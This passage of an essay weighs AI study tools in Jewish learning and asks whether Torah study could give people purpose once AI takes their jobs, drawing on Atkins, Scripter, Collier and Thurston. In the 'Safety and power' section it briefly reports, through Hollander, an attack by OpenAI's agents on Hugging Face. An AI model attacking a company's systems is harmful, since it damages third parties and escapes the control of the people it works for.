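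Sefaria refuses to build anything like the Maimonides bot for yet another reason. Kellman told eJewishPhilanthropy that Sefaria was "running in the other direction" because its mission is to give people a real experience of the texts. A bot that speaks for Maimonides invents words for him, and a beginner can't tell which words are his. When the reporter asked Aish's AI rabbi what Maimonides would say about stem-cell research, it answered with a sensible guess, that he would probably permit the work if it saved lives, and then referred the matter to living authorities.

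Sefaria released its own AI assistant in August 2026. It offers explanations and points readers to sources, but won't answer questions about halacha. It gave a writer for The Jewish Chronicle a wrong answer about which minor prophets are missing from the synagogue readings. Sara Wolkenfeld, Sefaria's chief learning officer, told the newspaper that her team deliberately did not build "an engaging conversation partner". Yochai, by contrast, is a conversation partner. It only borrows a sage's name, though, so the Maimonides objection applies less to it than to Bobby George's dream of putting questions to Aristotle.

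### One d'var Torah, prepared three ways

Suppose a woman called Miriam has agreed to speak in synagogue on Leviticus 26.

Working alone, she notices that the opening verse seems to say the same thing twice. She spends an evening finding out that Rashi, the medieval commentator, had the same difficulty and solved it with the idea of toil. She doesn't much like his solution, because the next verse promises rain and she can't see why rain should depend on study. She ends up talking about her father, who studied badly, every night, after closing his shop. She has become a better reader, she has toiled, and the congregation has heard from her. But she had no study partner, which would count as a loss in the tradition, and a beginner in her place might have given up after half an hour and gained nothing.

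Miriam finds her idea sooner with a tool that only asks questions. It asks what the verse repeats, shows her Rashi's comment, and asks whether she has ever seen toil do anybody good. She still has to think of her father and write the talk, but she gets less practice in noticing the problem for herself, which is much of what a good reader does. The help is worth that loss for a beginner, since Wolkenfeld finds that people without a Jewish education don't take naturally to questioning a text. Miriam needs the practice more than the help, so a better tool would wait before prompting her. Isserlein would regret losing the walk to the bookshelf, but she still does the self-searching Hollander asks for. The congregation still hears Miriam's own thoughts, though if half the speakers in the city use the same tool, its questions may shape many of their talks.

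A tool that writes the talk for Miriam produces a smooth piece on the value of toil in under a minute. If she reads it carefully, she will learn what Rashi said, as she would from a magazine. Koppel would say she has rented the Torah in it. Reading it aloud may still count as study in a limited sense, but without the toil. The congregation gets a decent talk with nothing of her father in it. Telling them that a machine wrote it would remove the deceit, but the talk would still have nothing of Miriam in it.

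The case is harder to judge if she gives the machine her father's story and her doubts about the rain, and has it choose the words. She did have something to say, but people often discover what they think by trying to write it down, and she has skipped that step.

Atkins's co-pilot reply is strongest against the claim that AI stops students from developing, because the questions leave Miriam most of the thinking and the Turkish experiment suggests that withholding answers prevents the worst harm. The reply also largely satisfies those who want a human sermon, since even My Jewish Learning allows the use of AI for research. It answers the claim that toil is worship, but only if the toil that matters is the thinking. It does not answer the Haredi leader, who wants study to involve a second soul.

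Atkins also applies the principle unevenly. Yochai will make the study sheet for a class, although much of what a teacher learns from preparing a class comes from choosing the sources. Yochai does refuse to write a d'var Torah, but a speaker who has run out of time on Friday afternoon can get the whole talk from another chatbot.

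## Whether learning can give purpose when machines do the work

Atkins says very little about jobs. He told Gross that he wanted his company to "inspire learning as a way of life", and then talked about study. Other people raised the subject of jobs in a June 2026 Jewish Insider article, but Atkins's own remarks there are about how chatbots should behave. Zvika Krieger, a rabbi in Berkeley who consults for Anthropic and OpenAI, expected "massive job dislocation" and pointed out that for much of history people's worth had depended on their profession. Atkins lists a 2025 post called "The Master of Wheat and the Pastry Baker", whose title refers to occupations, but its subtitle describes a debate running from the Talmud to the philosopher Leo Strauss.

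The Lightning Studios manifesto comes a little closer to addressing whether learning can give purpose when machines do the work. It describes philosophy as "a practice and way of life" rather than a credential, which would suit people who no longer need credentials. But its subject is citizenship, and it doesn't discuss what happens to people who lose their jobs.

The idea that study could give people the purpose they now get from paid work is an inference from Atkins's ideal, and he might not accept it. It is appealing because, if learning makes people flourish and AI makes good teaching cheap, people who lose their jobs to AI would also gain something better to do through it.

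### Freedom from labour

The hope that tools will free people for higher things is old. Religion News Service (2025) traces it to Aristotle, who held that people need leisure for contemplation, and to Augustine and Aquinas, who made that leisure into holy rest directed towards God. After the Reformation and the rise of capitalism, people came to see leisure as a reward for being productive. Marx expected machines to abolish drudgery, and Oscar Wilde imagined they would let everyone become an artist. Atkins's ideal is closer to Aristotle's, because he values study as more than a rest from work.

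The economist Alex Tabarrok told Fortune (2026) that people should think of more leisure as a good thing. According to the article's headline, he equates 40 per cent unemployment with a three-day week. Cutting a five-day week to three does remove 40 per cent of working hours, but it gives everyone two more days off, whereas 40 per cent unemployment leaves two in five workers without a job. Tabarrok accepts that the outcome depends on how society shares the gains.

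Some philosophers argue that people would be better off without jobs. Lucas Scripter opposes this view in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (2026), but sets out its best versions. John Danaher argues that people can find excellence, company and status in unpaid activities, and that most don't because their jobs take up their time. He also thinks the structure of paid work is bad because it is hierarchical and limits freedom. The physicist Max Tegmark lists learning among the things that could give people purpose outside the workplace.

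In *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, Daniel Susskind (2023) finds that the link between work and meaning varies greatly, both among today's workers and over time. Scripter quotes him as suspecting that people find meaning in whatever they spend most of their time doing. If he is right, people who studied all day would eventually find meaning in study.

Koppel (2024) gave an early Jewish version of the hope in *What Artificial Intelligence Has In Store for Judaism*, suggesting that Judaism might offer models of purposeful living while AI weakens some of people's deepest social and moral attachments. Communal study is an obvious candidate, because many adults already do it without pay. Koppel is much gloomier in the Jewish Action discussion, where he calls people's angst about AI "completely justified" and foresees catastrophe for those who find meaning in creative work, a group he thinks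 includes most people. The two positions are compatible, since a small community can have a good model of life that most people don't share.

History offers some evidence about what people do when work matters little to them. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier examines the increasingly common prediction that relationships will remain when machines do the work. The economist Alex Imas, for example, expects jobs to survive in a "relational sector" where customers want a human being. Collier thinks such predictions may come true, and dreads it. She looks at the courts of Louis XIV and the Russian empire, a set of rich women in a Midwestern city in the 1980s, and the Italian-American West End of Boston in the 1950s, where people had jobs but didn't think much about them. In each case, people's dignity came from belonging to a group, and they spent much of their energy deciding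 who belonged and keeping one another in line.

Atkins expects people to share what they learn because they are social creatures, but Collier describes two groups whose intense social life did little for learning. The historian Antoine Lilti studied what the hostesses and guests of the Paris salons wrote and found that these leisured people mostly exchanged political gossip, although the salons are famous for philosophical discussion. In the West End, a boy who did too well at school might face merciless bullying.

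Three cases can't settle the matter, and none of these groups treated study as a duty. A traditional Jewish study house is also close-knit and gossipy, but its members at least have to know the text. Collier's evidence suggests that free time and company won't lead people to study unless their community already honours it.

### Lives built around a job

Scripter's argument concerns the years in which machines take many jobs while a good part of the population still works, not a distant future in which nobody has a job. He accepts Susskind's point that the importance of work depends on circumstances, but uses it against Susskind, arguing that people alive today live in a society that has put work at its centre.

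He begins with what losing a job does to someone in such a society. Employment lets people contribute on a scale they couldn't manage alone. A dismissed nurse can still be kind to a neighbour, but can't run a ward. The unemployed also live among people who regard a job as proof of worth, and according to the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, they come to see themselves as freeloaders. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton have traced how the loss of jobs in working-class America led to the loss of marriages and communities, and finally to what they call deaths of despair.

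Scripter calls meaning "thick" when it comes from a relationship built up over years. He takes from Samuel Mortimer the idea that a worker's own commitment makes work meaningful, but adds that people can't commit to something new simply by deciding to. He also uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of a ground project, an undertaking so bound up with a person's existence that it gives them a reason to go on living. If driving a truck was somebody's ground project and self-driving trucks ended it, the driver might agree that studying the Talmud is a richer pursuit than hauling freight long distances and still have no wish to do it.

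Scripter concludes that other sources of meaning, even better ones, can't fully make up for the loss. He accepts that people can recover by forming new projects, sometimes suddenly, though for others the change is slow or never complete. He also accepts that later generations who have never had jobs may have nothing to mourn.

Atkins's September 2025 essay "The Bandit and the Scholar" is very probably named after Resh Lakish, the study partner who raised twenty-four objections. The Talmud says he was a bandit until Rabbi Yohanan persuaded him to study Torah, and that he became one of the great scholars of his time. He is a very good example of someone who changed his ground project. But years later the two men disagreed about when a sword or a knife counts as finished under the laws of purity, and Yohanan remarked that a bandit knows his trade. Resh Lakish retorted that the bandits had called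 him master too. The two never reconciled, and Resh Lakish fell ill and died.

Scripter's argument is convincing about people in the middle of their working lives. It also implies a limit to how much Atkins's software, Yochai, could help them, because Yochai makes a text easier to start studying and the truck driver doesn't want to study. The argument is much less convincing about a child starting school now, and it even supports Atkins in the case of people who already study. Miriam's father, who studied every night after closing his shop, would still have his books if the shop failed. But studying all day might satisfy him less than studying in the evening did, since part of the pleasure may have been getting away from the shop.

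### Safety and power

Max Hollander, who earlier wrote about what becomes of toil in the age of AI, grants in *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence* (Hollander, 2026) that it is worth asking what it means to be human. But he thinks recent events also call for a discussion of what responsibility Jews have for making the technology safe. His examples include the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, and the warnings that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the United Nations Security Council in September. He wants Jews to organize over AI as they did over civil rights and the climate.

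This dispute is about priorities. Atkins could agree with all of Hollander's argument, since people can both study and write to their representatives. Hollander's point still has some merit, because a community has a limited number of sermons and classes each year, and a future of leisured study is possible only if someone deals with the dangers first.

The argument about power is a more direct challenge to the hope for leisure. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht asks whether people would keep the power to defend good arrangements once AI had displaced most human work. Workers can strike because their employer needs them. A person with a free library, an AI tutor and no job would have no labor to withhold and would depend on other people's generosity. In *A coming age of leisure is a dangerous myth*, Johnston argues that true leisure has to be shaped by forces other than those behind work and profit,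 and that tech companies' business models are an obstacle to this. Lightning is also a company, although it gives its library away.

Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, describes a group of Haredi rabbis who met in Lakewood, New Jersey, in January 2026 to plan a communal fast in protest against AI. They feared that machines would automate Torah study and leave no room for human toil. Byron finds their views surprisingly close to those of people on the left who oppose data centres and big tech. Byron considers the threat to labour obvious but thinks both groups also sense a threat to something more elemental.

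These critics don't regard meaning as a distraction. They think a community should decide together whether to let AI in, whereas Atkins offers a tool and leaves the choice to each user. But they have difficulty getting people to comply. Other Haredi groups mocked the attempted ban, and the journalist Louis Keene told Byron that a rabbi's strictness doesn't matter if nobody follows the rule.

### What has happened in mathematics

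Mathematicians already face this question, because AI now does what many of them regarded as the centre of their work. They faced an early version of it in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. Their proof relied on a computer to check more cases than anyone could work through by hand.

The mathematician William Thurston, a Fields medalist, discussed the controversy that followed in his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true, and that people wanted to understand the proof as well. Thurston held that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of that.

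The idea that mathematics aims at understanding strongly supports Atkins's view of what study is for. If understanding is the goal, a machine's proof doesn't complete the work of mathematics, just as an English translation doesn't complete the study of the Talmud. Someone still has to work out why the result holds, much as a commentator does with a difficult verse.

Thurston's essay also hints at what the change takes away. Early in his career he proved so much about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the subject and warned newcomers off it. He concluded that people want understanding more than answers, but that they also need credit for theorems. A hard open problem used to be a good test because people could rarely solve one without understanding something new. Solving one earned a mathematician a reputation and often a job, and the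 hope of doing so kept students going through years of dull preparation. A machine can now produce the solution before anyone understands it. Whoever studies it afterwards may learn just as much, but a university has less reason to hire someone for understanding a result than for finding it.

It was also easier for Thurston to put understanding first because he had already won a Fields Medal. A student who has spent three years on a problem that a model then solves overnight is in the position Scripter describes. Even if Thurston is right about what matters in mathematics, the student may still be left without a career.

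### Income, growth, status and being needed

Study supplies almost no income. The largest group of people who devote their lives to it are Haredi men, many of whom study full time as adults, supported by stipends, their wives' wages and, in Israel, public money. The Forward describes the belief behind this life, that struggle can be its own reward and that getting stuck is a sign of progress. These men are the best evidence that learning can fill a working day for decades, though they rely on outside support and most have prepared for this life since childhood.

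Study is strongest as a source of personal growth. An AI model's command of the whole Talmud doesn't reduce how much a reader has left to learn, and a person can start at eighty. Unlike most hobbies, Torah study is also a duty, which gives people a reason to study even on days when they don't seem to be improving.

Study can bring status in communities that honour it. Haredi families, for example, look for scholars as sons-in-law. A slow student there has a hard time, though, because there are few other ways to earn respect. Collier's best argument for ordinary employment is that it lets people earn respect in thousands of different occupations, so a waitress who isn't good at studying can still be proud of being good at her job.

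Being needed is the hardest of the four for study to supply, because study for its own sake isn't meant to be useful to anybody. Collier quotes a Las Vegas bartender, out of work in the pandemic, who did not want "free money for no work" and said, "We want to feel useful." One of the rich Midwestern volunteers admitted that she enjoyed the "illusion of being useful".

A *chavruta* is the exception, because each partner needs the other. Rabbi Yohanan despaired when he lost Resh Lakish because he couldn't study properly without him, and few employees are needed that much. People who teach beginners are needed too. So if study is to replace work as a way of being needed, it matters a great deal whether Atkins is right that Yochai's users will go on to study with and teach other people. His software could also make that less likely, because a user can skip a session without letting anyone down,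 while someone whose study partner is waiting at the synagogue has to turn up.
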